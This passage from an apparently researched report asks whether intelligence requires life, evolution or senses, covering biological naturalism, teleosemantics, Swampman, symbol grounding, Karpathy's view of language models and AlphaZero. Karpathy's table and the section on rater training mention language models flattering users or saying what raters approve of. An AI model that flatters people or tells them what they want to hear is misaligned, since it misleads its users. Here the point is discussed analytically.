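Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm cannot capture relevance completely, though they accept that it can imitate parts of what organisms do. They call this an incompleteness argument and compare it with Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system leaves some truths unproved. But mathematicians prove a great deal despite Gödel's theorem, and a machine could get many people out of burning hotels without capturing relevance completely. The hotel guest does not find what is relevant in every case either.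 On the usual definitions of intelligence, a sufficiently good imitation of finding what is relevant is a way of finding it.

Some researchers accept much of the biology without drawing the same conclusion. *Closing the Loop* (2024) objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only Turing machines and conventional computers, and ignore other kinds of computation. Dodig-Crnkovic (2014), in *Modeling Life as Cognitive Info-Computation*, treats cognition as a network of autopoietic processes in living things, but regards those processes as natural computation that engineers could apply in artificial systems. *Realize What Matters* (2026) takes an earlier theory of relevance by John Vervaeke, one of Jaeger's co-authors, and turns it into computational principles for organising large amounts of information. This suggests that computers may be able to use a substantial part of the theory, though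 it does not refute the claim that something would always be left out. How much they can use depends on how well machines perform, which people can test.

### Biological naturalism

Seth defends *biological naturalism*, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. This view does not imply that only living systems are intelligent. Seth follows Legg and Hutter in defining intelligence by what a system can do, not by what it experiences. He thinks the laws of nature probably allow intelligence and consciousness to exist without each other.

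Seth's positive case begins with perception. According to a theory called predictive processing, what we see is the brain's best guess about what caused the signals from our eyes. The brain corrects this guess when its predictions fail. Seth thinks emotions and moods are similar guesses about the state of the body. In his view, their main purpose is to keep conditions such as blood pressure within safe limits, which would explain why emotions and moods feel good or bad.

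He then argues that this regulation extends down to single cells. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and some of their electrical pulses seem to protect them from a build-up of harmful chemicals. In a computer, we can separate the program from the machine that runs it. If we can't do the same in the brain, it is less plausible that consciousness is a program that happens to run on living cells.

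Seth distinguishes two claims. The stronger is that consciousness depends on living material. The weaker, which he considers easier to defend, is that we can understand consciousness only in light of our nature as living things. Even if the weaker claim is true of human beings, it doesn't follow that every conscious thing must be alive, since we would expect an evolved animal's experiences to have a lot to do with its body. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

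Seth's view could be true without ruling out a lifeless intelligence, because simulating some things also produces them. A simulated rainstorm does not make anything wet, and Seth thinks a simulated brain might likewise have no experiences. But a contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, an online discussion, points out that a simulated calculator does add and multiply. Finding a proof or planning a route seems to be like adding. If a simulated mathematician produces a correct proof, the proof is as good as any other. The two sides disagree about whether experience is more like adding or more like rain.

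Seth largely accepts this point about intelligence. He says that because intelligence is about doing, a sufficiently accurate simulation may count as the real thing. He leaves open whether some kinds of intelligence depend on biological processes that silicon could never imitate well enough. If so, there would be tasks that no lifeless machine could do. This claim needs different evidence from biological naturalism, because a machine that passed every test of intelligence would refute only the claim about tasks.

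### Replacing a brain one cell at a time

The best-known functionalist argument about consciousness is a thought experiment that Chalmers developed from earlier versions. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of a woman's neurons with a silicon device that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did.
2. They continue until her whole brain is silicon. Because each part does what the old one did, she behaves as before throughout.
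3. If consciousness required living cells, her experience would either vanish suddenly, when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron, or fade gradually.
4. It is hard to believe that a single neuron could make so much difference.
5. If her experience faded, she would go on sincerely describing the bright red of a tomato when she could hardly see any colour at all. She would be reasoning normally but would be badly wrong about her own experience.
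6. This is implausible too, so she would probably remain conscious.

Seth reports that the philosopher Ned Block thinks the argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on living material, the woman's experience would change as the surgeons worked, and she might not notice. Functionalists can reply that the fifth step claims only that this is hard to believe, not that it is impossible. Some patients who go blind after brain damage insist that they can see, but their judgement is usually impaired in other ways, whereas the woman's would be intact.

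Other critics doubt that the surgeons could carry out the first step. The philosopher Rosa Cao points out that neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that spreads freely through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect the gas at an enormous number of places. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that metabolism, electrical fields and precise timing also affect what neurons do, so silicon parts would change how the brain worked and how the woman behaved. If her behaviour changed, we would have less reason to assume her experience stayed the same.

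These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will ever perform the operation, but weaker reasons to doubt that a lifeless mind is metaphysically possible. Such a mind is possible if there could have been a lifeless material with the right properties, even if silicon isn't one. And as *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out, a physical difference between an artificial process and a biological one does not by itself show that the biological one is necessary, because the artificial one may still do the same job.

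The thought experiment is much more convincing about intelligence. If the woman still solves the same problems in the same ways, she has kept her capacity to solve them, and intelligence involves nothing further that she could have lost. Cao's and Godfrey-Smith's objections are also weaker here. A replacement that ignored nitric oxide might give the woman different moods or a worse memory for faces, but she could still be highly intelligent. An artificial mind does not have to copy anyone's brain exactly to think.

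### What the experts in one survey believed

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The first question was how likely it is that such minds are possible in principle. Among the 66 who answered, the median was 90%, the mean was 86.4%, and the most common answer was 100%.

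Many participants thought that experience depends on how a brain functions, and some gave the gradual-replacement argument. Others answered that consciousness might require a biological basis. Someone complained that "possible" could mean logically possible or possible under the actual laws of nature, and that a person might reasonably give the two very different probabilities.

The sample consisted of 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no expertise. Caviola and Saad found them partly through their own contacts and research groups that study digital minds. Most reported some connection with communities that take the idea seriously, such as effective altruism and AI safety. People who think digital minds are impossible are unlikely to spend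 their careers studying them, so the survey probably overstates how many experts share this confidence. For comparison, Caviola and Saad cite a study in which about 25% of the public thought AI systems could ever have "real feelings" and 44% thought it was impossible.

The survey also asked about experience, so the 90% figure does not estimate the chance that a lifeless intelligence is possible. On a later question closer to that subject, most participants thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AI that could match or outperform humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. They seem to have found it easy to imagine a highly capable machine that experienced nothing.

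### Being alive without having evolved

Even if a thinking thing has to be alive, it might not have to be a product of evolution. Whether something is alive depends on what it is doing now, not on how it came to exist. Suppose chemists designed a new kind of cell and assembled it from bottled ingredients. Once it began to maintain itself, it would be autopoietic, and running out of food would be as bad for it as for any other cell, even though it had no ancestors.

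Nobody has made such a cell. Seth notes that synthetic biologists have so far modified existing cells instead of creating them from scratch. He also describes xenobots, self-organising clusters of frog cells from the biologist Michael Levin's laboratory. They behave in ways we would not expect from the cells' usual role or evolutionary history. Natural selection produced the cells but never favoured anything like a xenobot. *Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's article, cites such mixtures of evolved and engineered material as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious.

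The first living things may be an actual example of life that did not evolve. Some of Jaeger and colleagues have argued that natural selection cannot begin until there are systems that maintain and reproduce themselves. If so, the first living things existed before natural selection began. Many biologists think that selection started earlier, among molecules that copied themselves, in which case the first cells had already evolved. The two sides disagree about what happened, but both can accept that a cell without ancestors would be alive.

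Bruiger resists this conclusion because he thinks embodiment requires a history that may be impossible to duplicate. But he also says that things matter to organisms because organisms depend on their surroundings, and the chemists' cell would depend on its surroundings from the first minute. Natural selection may well be the only practical way to get a complicated organism, but he would need a separate reason to think that the past itself makes a difference, such as the claim that a creature's thoughts are about things only because of what its ancestors' brain states were selected to do.

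A living intelligence without ancestors would be pure in the origin sense. It could also be free of many human limits, because the definition of autopoiesis doesn't require slow signals or a small working memory. It would not be pure in the bare sense, since it would have to look after itself, but its needs might have little in common with ours. It might need coolant and silicon, for example, but not sleep, friends or high status.

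## Can thoughts have meaning without senses or an evolutionary history?

A cell that chemists assembled could be alive without ancestors, but it is less clear that a mind without ancestors could think about anything. When a woman believes that her cat is on the roof, some state of her brain is about the cat. It isn't obvious what makes this so, since the states that are about her rent also consist of cells and electrical activity. If a thought gets its content from the senses, or from a history of natural selection, some pure intelligences could process information without having any thoughts.

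The simplest answer is that a brain state is about whatever causes states of that type. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls this the crude causal theory and explains why it fails. Suppose a woman sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for her cat. The paper has caused the same type of state that cats cause, so according to the crude theory, states of that type represent cats or crumpled paper. The theory therefore wrongly implies that she made no mistake.

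A theory of content has to allow for thoughts that are wrong and for thoughts about things that are absent or do not exist. Hearing about someone else's childhood dog may remind a man of his own childhood cat, and people can think about unicorns, which have never caused anything.

### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a version of this problem for computers in 1990. He described someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word she looks up is defined by more characters that she has to look up, so she never gets from the characters to the things they stand for.

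Harnad thought that AI programs that manipulate symbols by fixed rules were in the same position. Users can read meaning into the output, but he described this meaning as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). The *symbol grounding problem* is his name for the task of explaining how symbols could have a meaning of their own.

His solution, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) explains, was that a basic set of symbols gets its meaning from two kinds of sensory representation. *Iconic* representations copy the patterns that objects produce on our sense organs, and *categorical* representations keep only the features that distinguish one kind of object from another. A child who can recognise horses and stripes could then learn what "zebra" means from a description. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary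 Definitions?* (2008), which Harnad co-wrote, examines how many words someone would need to know through the senses before she could learn the rest from a dictionary.

If Harnad is right, a mind that never had senses would have no meaningful symbols. But in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that his account only connects one kind of representation with another. Linking the word "horse" to a mental image gives the word meaning only if the image is already about horses, and we still need to explain what makes it about horses.

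They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a machine that learns to predict the recordings. The machine's word for a football would be richly connected to images of pitches and the movements of kicking. Yet the machine, like a system that had learned only from text, would never have encountered a football. So sensory representations are not enough for content, though they might still be necessary.

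### What could a mind without senses think about?

Chalmers (2024) argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that thought does not require senses. His pure thinkers have never been able to sense anything and cannot form mental images. They are purer than Avicenna's floating man, who could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers defines sensing broadly, to include any input from outside, any sensory experience and any picture-like representation. This makes his position harder to defend, because a pure thinker must lack all three.

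He starts with arithmetic. We can apparently conceive of a system with no senses that judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Chalmers takes this as a reason to think such a system is possible unless something defeats it, and he considers several candidates:

- *Concepts may consist partly of sensory material.* This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Chalmers reports that the psychological evidence favours non-sensory representations in abstract subjects such as mathematics.
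- *Thoughts may depend on the thinker's surroundings.* Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different chemical, XYZ, looks and tastes exactly like water. When people there say "water", they mean XYZ, even if their brains match ours. But it is hard to construct a similar example for "two plus two is four".
- *Thinking may require a body or bodily movement.* Some thinking may, but arithmetic seems to need only mental actions.

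Each of these is a good reason to think that *some* thoughts require something a pure thinker lacks. It would show that pure thinkers are impossible only if it applied to every thought.

Chalmers admits that thinking may have a hidden essence, as gold does, and that this essence may involve the senses. A pure thinker would then only be doing what he calls "schminking". He doubts this would matter much, since a system that schminked would be in many ways on a par with one that thought.

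He also considers a pure thinker that can receive and produce language without seeing or hearing it. The table shows which concepts he thinks each mind could have.

| Concepts | Pure thinker | Pure thinker with language |
|---|---|---|
| Number, logic, truth, cause, self | Yes | Yes |
| Space | As mathematical structure only | Arguably the same |
| Water, Barack Obama | Only by description | Yes |
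| Red, painful, loud | Only partly | Only partly |

Language makes such a difference to the third row because other people have encountered the things it describes. A mind that read enough sentences about Obama could think about him, as we can think about people we know only from newspapers. The writers' use of his name goes back, through other people, to the man. But the mind would not learn what red looks like by reading about it.

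A pure thinker without language could still wonder about the outside world. It could suppose that something else causes its thoughts, or that there are three quantities related by a certain law. Chalmers calls such a mind *structuralist*, because it could think about how things are related but not about what they are like.

But structure alone doesn't determine what a thought is about. A map of four dots in a row, with gaps of one, two and three inches, fits four villages along a railway line and also four trees in a garden, and the dots don't determine which it represents. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that such matches are trivially easy to find. If a pure thinker thought only that *some* things stand in *some* relations with a certain pattern, almost any world with enough things in it would make the thought true.

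Chalmers can reply that a pure thinker means something more specific, because it has the concepts of cause and law. This seems less secure than the case of arithmetic. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the meaning of "and" lies entirely in its role in reasoning, so a mind that used it correctly would have nothing more to learn about its meaning. But the rules for reasoning about causes might fit some other relation equally well. The best answer may be that a pure thinker able to observe its own thinking would find examples of causation there, whenever one thought led to another.

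### Zoe

The philosopher Uriah Kriegel imagines a woman named Zoe, who has no sensory experience, no pleasure or pain and no emotions, but is a mathematical genius. Kriegel uses her to argue that conscious thought has a character of its own, which does not consist of inner speech or images. For example, when someone suddenly understands a proof, their experience changes, and Kriegel would say the change may not consist of hearing words or seeing diagrams in their head.

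Sacchi and Voltolini (2016), in *Another Argument for Cognitive Phenomenology*, agree with Kriegel that Zoe is metaphysically possible and give a further argument for this. Adam Pautz attacks a stronger view, that the experience of thinking determines what a thought is about. According to *Cognitive Phenomenology*, which defends that view, Pautz objects that it would allow any such experience to occur with quite different sensations and behaviour. Someone could then think about prime numbers while feeling and acting exactly like a person thinking about lunch. Pautz considers such combinations impossible.

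Zoe's case is weaker evidence for pure thinkers than it seems. As Chalmers notes, Kriegel allows her to have had sensory experiences in the past, and her brain still processes sensory information unconsciously. So her concepts could have come from her senses. Her case may still show that a mind without sensation could be conscious. Chalmers adds that pure thinkers might be possible even if Kriegel is wrong, as long as a being with no experiences can think.

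### How natural selection could give a brain state its content

Aquinas explained why an angel's ideas match the world by saying that God made both. *Teleosemantics* is an attempt to explain the match between thoughts and things by what brain states were selected to do. The usual example is a frog that flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. One version of the explanation goes roughly as follows:

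1. In the frog's ancestors, passing flies often caused a certain brain state, which made the frog snap.
2. Snapping often caught a fly, so frogs with this mechanism ate better and had more offspring.
3. Frogs have the mechanism today because of what it did for their ancestors, and this gives it a function. In the same way, the heart's function is to pump blood and not to make a thumping noise, because only the pumping helped animals survive.
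4. Something can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased heart is still for pumping blood.
5. The brain state represents what had to be there for the mechanism to do its job, which was food.
6. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the state occurs without any food, so the frog has misrepresented the pellet.

The history explains how a thought can be wrong, which the crude causal theory could not do. Paper can cause the woman's cat state, but the state's function is to represent cats, so her thought is mistaken. This function comes from natural selection, so nobody has to have intended it.

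In *Teleosemantics* (2016), David Papineau gives the example of a monkey's alarm call. Using terms from Ruth Millikan, who published one of the first versions of the theory in 1984, he distinguishes the *producer* of the call from its *consumers*, the monkeys that respond. The call's meaning depends on when their response would help them survive. If they run up a tree, which protects them from leopards but not from eagles, the call means that there is a leopard.

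### Is the frog thinking about food?

Supporters of teleosemantics disagree about which part of a state's history determines its content. Millikan looks at the systems that use the state. Snapping fed a frog's ancestors only when food was in front of them, so she thinks the state that triggers snapping represents frog food.

Karen Neander works out what a mental state represents by looking at the systems that produce it. A frog's eyes and brain cannot detect nutrition, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for responding to it. She concludes that the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving. On this view, a frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly, but a brain-damaged frog that snaps at its own leg does not.

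The philosopher Paul Pietroski made this disagreement clearer with an imaginary species, the kimu. A mutation makes them respond to red, and they enjoy the sight so much that they climb a hill every morning to look for it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the new brain state represents a place without snorf, even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Neander's theory implies that it represents red, which seems more plausible.

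Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of *indicating*, or carrying reliable information about. He worried about ocean bacteria that use tiny internal magnets to steer down to oxygen-free mud. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. We could say that their magnets misrepresented where the mud was, or that they correctly represented the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested in 1986 that only a creature that can learn new ways of detecting something represents that thing in particular. He later dropped this requirement for content but still thought learning was necessary for content to explain behaviour.

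Papineau starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's content is what would have to be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. Suppose a man who wants food goes to the fridge. This will satisfy his desire only if the fridge contains food, so the belief behind his action is that it does.

On Papineau's theory, a pure intelligence without desires would have no beliefs either, at least of the basic kind. Millikan's theory requires that some system once benefited from using a state, and a mind that needs nothing would have difficulty meeting that requirement. Neander's account depends on sensory systems, so it cannot explain what a pure intelligence's thoughts are about, but she offers it only as an account of perception.

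All four theories also need to explain thoughts that never helped anyone reproduce, such as beliefs about quarks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such sophisticated concepts as the most serious problem for teleosemantics. Many supporters reply that learning is also a kind of selection, because it keeps what works and discards the rest.

Millikan adds that a new state can inherit a function from the mechanism that made it. An octopus's skin may form a pattern that no octopus has had before, to match a rock that no octopus has seen, but the pattern still has the function of hiding the octopus. Similarly, an evolved ability to learn could give functions to new concepts. If human thoughts about quarks depend on learning in this way, a mind that learned without having evolved might have thoughts too.

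### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance and forming an exact duplicate of him. The duplicate, called Swampman, has no parents or past, but he talks about philosophy with Davidson's friends, who find him as witty as ever.

On a historical theory of functions, no part of Swampman has a function, so teleosemantics implies that none of his brain states has content. It seems wrong that he cannot believe there is a chair in front of him even while he is walking round it, though it's not surprising that he cannot remember Davidson's childhood, which he didn't live through. Swampman is also a pure intelligence in the origin sense, so if he has no thoughts, other minds without ancestors may have none either.

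Some philosophers accept this conclusion. Dretske imagines that a storm in a junkyard assembles a replica of his old car, except that the needle on the "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. He argues that the gauge isn't broken, though we might want to say it is, because it was never for measuring anything. He thinks we should likewise revise our first impression of Swampman.

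This seems right about the gauge, but Swampman may have experiences. If he looks at a tomato and has the same red sensation as Davidson, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that state already has content. Dretske could avoid the problem because he also held that consciousness depends on content, so Swampman would have no experiences. Anyone who finds it hard to believe that Swampman has no thoughts will probably find it even harder to believe that he has no experiences.

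Millikan and Neander reply that our reaction to the Swampman story is not evidence, because they are offering a theory of what content really is, as chemists did for water. XYZ would not be water even if everyone mistook it for water, and Swampman's states may likewise resemble thoughts without being thoughts. This position is consistent, but it needs independent evidence that history gives *our* thoughts their content. If a theory based on what a brain can do now explained existing animals equally well, the comparison with water would give us no reason to prefer the historical theory.

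A more cautious supporter could restrict teleosemantics to the actual world. The theory would then explain how existing creatures came to have thoughts, and Swampman would not be a counterexample because he does not exist. But for the same reason, the theory could not show that an imagined pure intelligence would have no thoughts.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to come from more recent events. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that, on his view, a system's states can acquire content once the system interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. Swampman, for example, might reach for a cup, miss it and adjust his aim. After enough of these corrections, his brain states would have functions. Shea also allows a state to get a function from helping to keep an organism alive, which fits well with autopoiesis.

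It is still odd that Swampman's first "good morning" expresses no thought when the same words might express one the next day, but this is much easier to accept than a lifetime without thoughts. If Shea is right, a mind needs some history, but that history could be short and need not include ancestors.

### Can training or design replace evolution?

Unlike Swampman, a designed mind has a history. Its designers had purposes, and they may also have trained it by letting it try things and strengthening whatever worked.

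A designer's purpose cannot by itself give a system's states meaning for the system. A fuel gauge's needle represents the amount of fuel in a tank only because people decided that it would. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) calls this *derived intentionality*, which outsiders give to a system, and contrasts it with the *intrinsic* kind, in which a state means something for the subject that has it. Designers' purposes also could not explain content in general, because a purpose already has content.

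Human involvement in shaping a mind doesn't by itself make the content of its thoughts borrowed. Pigeon breeders have produced homing pigeons over many generations by keeping the birds that found their way back. Most breeders knew nothing about pigeon brains, and they never decided what any brain state should mean, so the pigeon's sense of where home is belongs to the pigeon. Training a neural network is similar, since the programmers choose what counts as success but usually don't assign meanings to the network's internal states.

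*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a possible problem for teleosemantics. Selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only in a system that already uses its states to guide behaviour, so teleosemantics seems to presuppose the kind of organisation whose origin it would have to explain. This may be a serious gap in an account of how representation began on Earth. It is less of a problem for a designed mind, because engineers can build that organisation, just as our genes build ours.

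What a trained system represents depends on what its training rewards. Language models first learn to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in human writing. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that this stage strengthens a tendency to produce probable words, whether or not they are appropriate. If most writers repeated a false story about Napoleon, training would reward a model for repeating it.

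Developers often add a second stage of training. People rank the model's answers by standards such as honesty, a separate program learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the model to score well with that program. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this gives the model the function of producing true statements. If so, a false answer is a misrepresentation, like the frog's snap at a pellet on Millikan's theory, and not just an improbable string of words.

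However, the people who rank the answers can reward only what they believe. If most of them think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the training will favour that answer. We could say that the model's function is to be accurate and the training sometimes goes wrong, or that its function is to say what these people will approve of. This is much the same dispute as the one about the kimu. Neander's approach seems to support the second description, since the training responds to approval and not directly to truth.

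The answer is clearer when the feedback comes from the world. Suppose a robot learns to pick up cups by trying different grips and keeping those that work. Whether the cup stays in its hand doesn't depend on what anyone believes. The internal states that guide the robot's grip by tracking the cup's position would have a history of success and failure with real cups. On Shea's view, that is the right sort of history to give those states meaning, and it doesn't require natural selection.

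### Content of its own or content borrowed from its makers

Everything that a system trained only on text knows about the world comes through people, which raises another difficulty. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models get around the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, since all their training material started out as human content. If so, their words may get their meaning from people, as the words in a library do.

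Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that most people depend on others in the same way. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because we heard of it from people who heard of it from physicists. They distinguish *how* a system came to have content from *whether* it has any. A student who learned everything she knows about uranium from her teacher can still think about it after he dies.

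*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) warns that this kind of appeal to history can make reference "too thin" by reducing it to a historical link between a word and an object. A photocopy of the word "uranium" also has a history that leads back to physicists, but a photocopier doesn't think about uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière can agree, because they also require an internal state to carry information about the thing it represents, and the system's history to have given that state the function of carrying the information. Copying a word does not give a photocopier any such function.

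For similar reasons, resemblance is not enough for meaning. Language models trained on text can develop internal representations of colours that are arranged much like the colours themselves. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models with different designs can have similar arrangements without being sensitive to the same property.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that the relevant kind of grounding is a direct connection with things in the world, but thinks the grounding problem remains unsolved. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the models' words mean nothing because they lack the necessary intentions behind them. The models choose each word by calculating probabilities, whereas a woman giving a visitor directions to a university first considers the possible routes.

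An objection based on intentions applies to speech more than to thought. A frog doesn't intend to tell anyone anything, but its brain states can still be about something on every version of teleosemantics we have considered. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can represent things, and leave open whether the model understands them or has a mind.

We can test whether content is borrowed by asking what would happen if its interpreters disappeared. If everyone who could read a fuel gauge died, it would be hard to say what made a stuck needle wrong. But the robot that had learned to pick up cups could still misjudge where a cup was and drop it. That would still be a failure, because the robot learned the difference between success and failure by handling cups itself.

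A sealed computer that had learned to prove theorems is a harder case because it does not handle physical objects. Suppose a checking program inside it had rejected every invalid proof during training. If the meaning of logical and numerical concepts lies in their role in reasoning, as Chalmers's account suggests, the computer could have thoughts about prime numbers without sensing anything. Its training would also give those thoughts a history, so an invalid step would be a failure by a standard it had learned to meet. But it could not think about the engineers who built it, except perhaps as whatever caused its thoughts.

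## Do existing AI systems count as examples?

Engineers have built systems that write essays, prove theorems and play games, and none of them has biological ancestors. Whether any of them is a pure intelligence depends on which sense of "pure" we use and on how much of the system came from people, who evolved.

### Karpathy's ghosts

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* (2025) that animal minds occupy one small region of a much larger space of possible minds. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, and attributes the difference between them and animal minds to the pressures that shaped each.

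| | Animals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Main pressures | Survival and reproduction, often in social groups | Predicting human text, solving set problems, pleasing users |
| Typical results | Fear, anger, curiosity, interest in status | Imitation of human writing, guessing what a task rewards, flattery |
| Cost of failing a task | Possibly death | Usually a slightly lower score |
| Learning | Continues through life | Leaves the model's stored settings unchanged after training |

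The third row explains why Karpathy expects models' abilities to be more uneven than animals'. An animal that is very good at finding food but never notices predators will leave few offspring, while a model can succeed commercially even if it miscounts the letter "r" in "strawberry".

Karpathy describes the models' tendencies as urges and cravings, but his contrast doesn't depend on models feeling anything, since training strengthens whatever earns a reward. He also says that "commercial evolution" shapes models more than biological evolution does, because companies keep the versions that customers like. This is a kind of selection, but it isn't biological, so language models are pure in the origin sense.

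Existing AI systems qualify only narrowly, though. Karpathy adds that the first contact is muddled, because models take in human artefacts and so remain rooted in animal intelligence. In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he calls models "ghosts" that developers make by imitating what people have put on the internet. In an earlier post, quoted in Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, he suggests that ghosts may be to animals as planes are to birds. This comparison understates how much models take from humans, because nobody built aeroplanes by training them on recordings of birds. A closer comparison is a plaster cast of a face, which did not itself evolve but copies a shape that did.

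Language models also escape some human limits. When a model answers, it can consult text that Karpathy compares to working memory. This text can include a whole chapter of a book, far more than a person can hold in mind. What a model learned in training is more like a hazy memory of something read a year ago. However, a person can remember today's conversation next month, while a model with fixed weights has to be given the conversation again.

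Language models are far from pure in the bare sense because they contain an enormous amount of particular knowledge. Karpathy thinks this may hold them back by making them rely on what is already on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of this knowledge and keep a "cognitive core", which would contain methods of problem-solving without the facts. A cognitive core would be closer to pure in this sense than any current model. But it would still have inductive biases, and some of them would probably be human biases if its methods came from human text.

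### Human errors and strange errors

If models inherit human ways of thinking, we would expect them to make human mistakes. One such mistake is the *framing effect*, in which people judge a treatment differently when a doctor mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. *CogBias* (2026) tested three models on questions about such biases. On the framing questions, their average accuracy was 17.7%, and instructions to avoid bias raised it only to 24.3%. On questions about preferring a small reward now to a larger one later, the instructions lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 21.8%.

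A model can have low accuracy without making the errors a person would. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) measured the direction of models' errors, with negative scores when a model moved away from the typical human bias. The average was negative for every model, between −0.23 and −0.10, however much the model reasoned before answering. The exception was *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Models designed to reason at length were no less biased than similar models without this ability. Their bias was 0.031 higher, but with only 30 test items, that difference could easily be chance.

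A model that moves away from a human bias may be overcorrecting. Someone who has read that people exaggerate the danger of flying might underestimate it. Human writing contains many explanations of famous biases, so a model could learn the warnings along with the mistakes, and the overcorrection would then also come from us. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the biased errors that earlier studies found on classic tests. Learning the warnings might help explain this change, but some of the tests are so well known that the models may have learned the answers.

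Models also make mistakes that few humans would make. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term *strange intelligence* for intelligence that works very differently from ours, and *familiar intelligence* for intelligence that resembles ours. An intelligence may be familiar in its behavior but strange in its inner workings.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is image recognition. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly now gives an absurd answer. Critics take this as proof that the program never understood the picture. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in which such programs responded consistently to real features of the images that humans cannot see. They also point out that optical illusions fool us in ways that might seem ridiculous to a being immune to them, and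 we don't conclude that humans lack intelligence.

This is a good reply to the critics, but an intelligence can be strange without being pure. A strange error shows that a system has a limit we lack, but it doesn't show whether the system has escaped ours. AI systems seem to share some of our limits and to have others of their own. Language models are prone to anchoring, as we are, and image-recognition programs can misidentify a photograph after changes that no person would notice.

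### Learning Go without human games

We can learn more about what intelligence owes to humans from systems that never studied human behaviour. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which had learned partly from human games, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, described a successor called AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games at all. It learned roughly as follows:

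1. A neural network with random settings looks at the board, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. The program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations, then plays the move that this search favours.
3. It plays both sides until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its suggestions come closer to the moves the search chose, and its estimates come closer to the actual result.
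5. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats.

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, playing 4.9 million games against itself, and then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version trained for 40 days and won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a program that was stronger than the one that beat Lee and had first been trained on human games.

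Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to imitate expert players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but it was worse at winning. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences and later preferred some that professionals had not used. It was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, which are long chases across the board that human beginners learn early.

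AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess and shogi as well as Go. In 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*). It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

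People still gave AlphaZero a great deal. They supplied the rules, which let it simulate the result of any move perfectly, and they made winning its goal. They also chose the search method and a network architecture that suits patterns on a grid. AlphaGo Zero's designers even built in the fact that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. But AlphaZero's network began with random settings and at first played random moves, so it started with less skill than a newborn zebra, which, as Karpathy points out, can run after its mother within minutes.

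AlphaZero is a much better example of purity in the origin sense than a language model is, because its skill doesn't come from imitating evolved creatures. But it is a poor example of intelligence in this report's sense, which requires success across varied situations. AlphaZero plays board games, which Jaeger and colleagues call small worlds, and can't do everyday tasks such as planning a shopping trip.

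Learning without humans doesn't prevent strange errors either. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to exploit KataGo, which learned Go mainly by playing itself. Human amateurs can easily beat the exploiting program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. KataGo cannot have picked up this weakness from reading about human games.

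### Learning from experience

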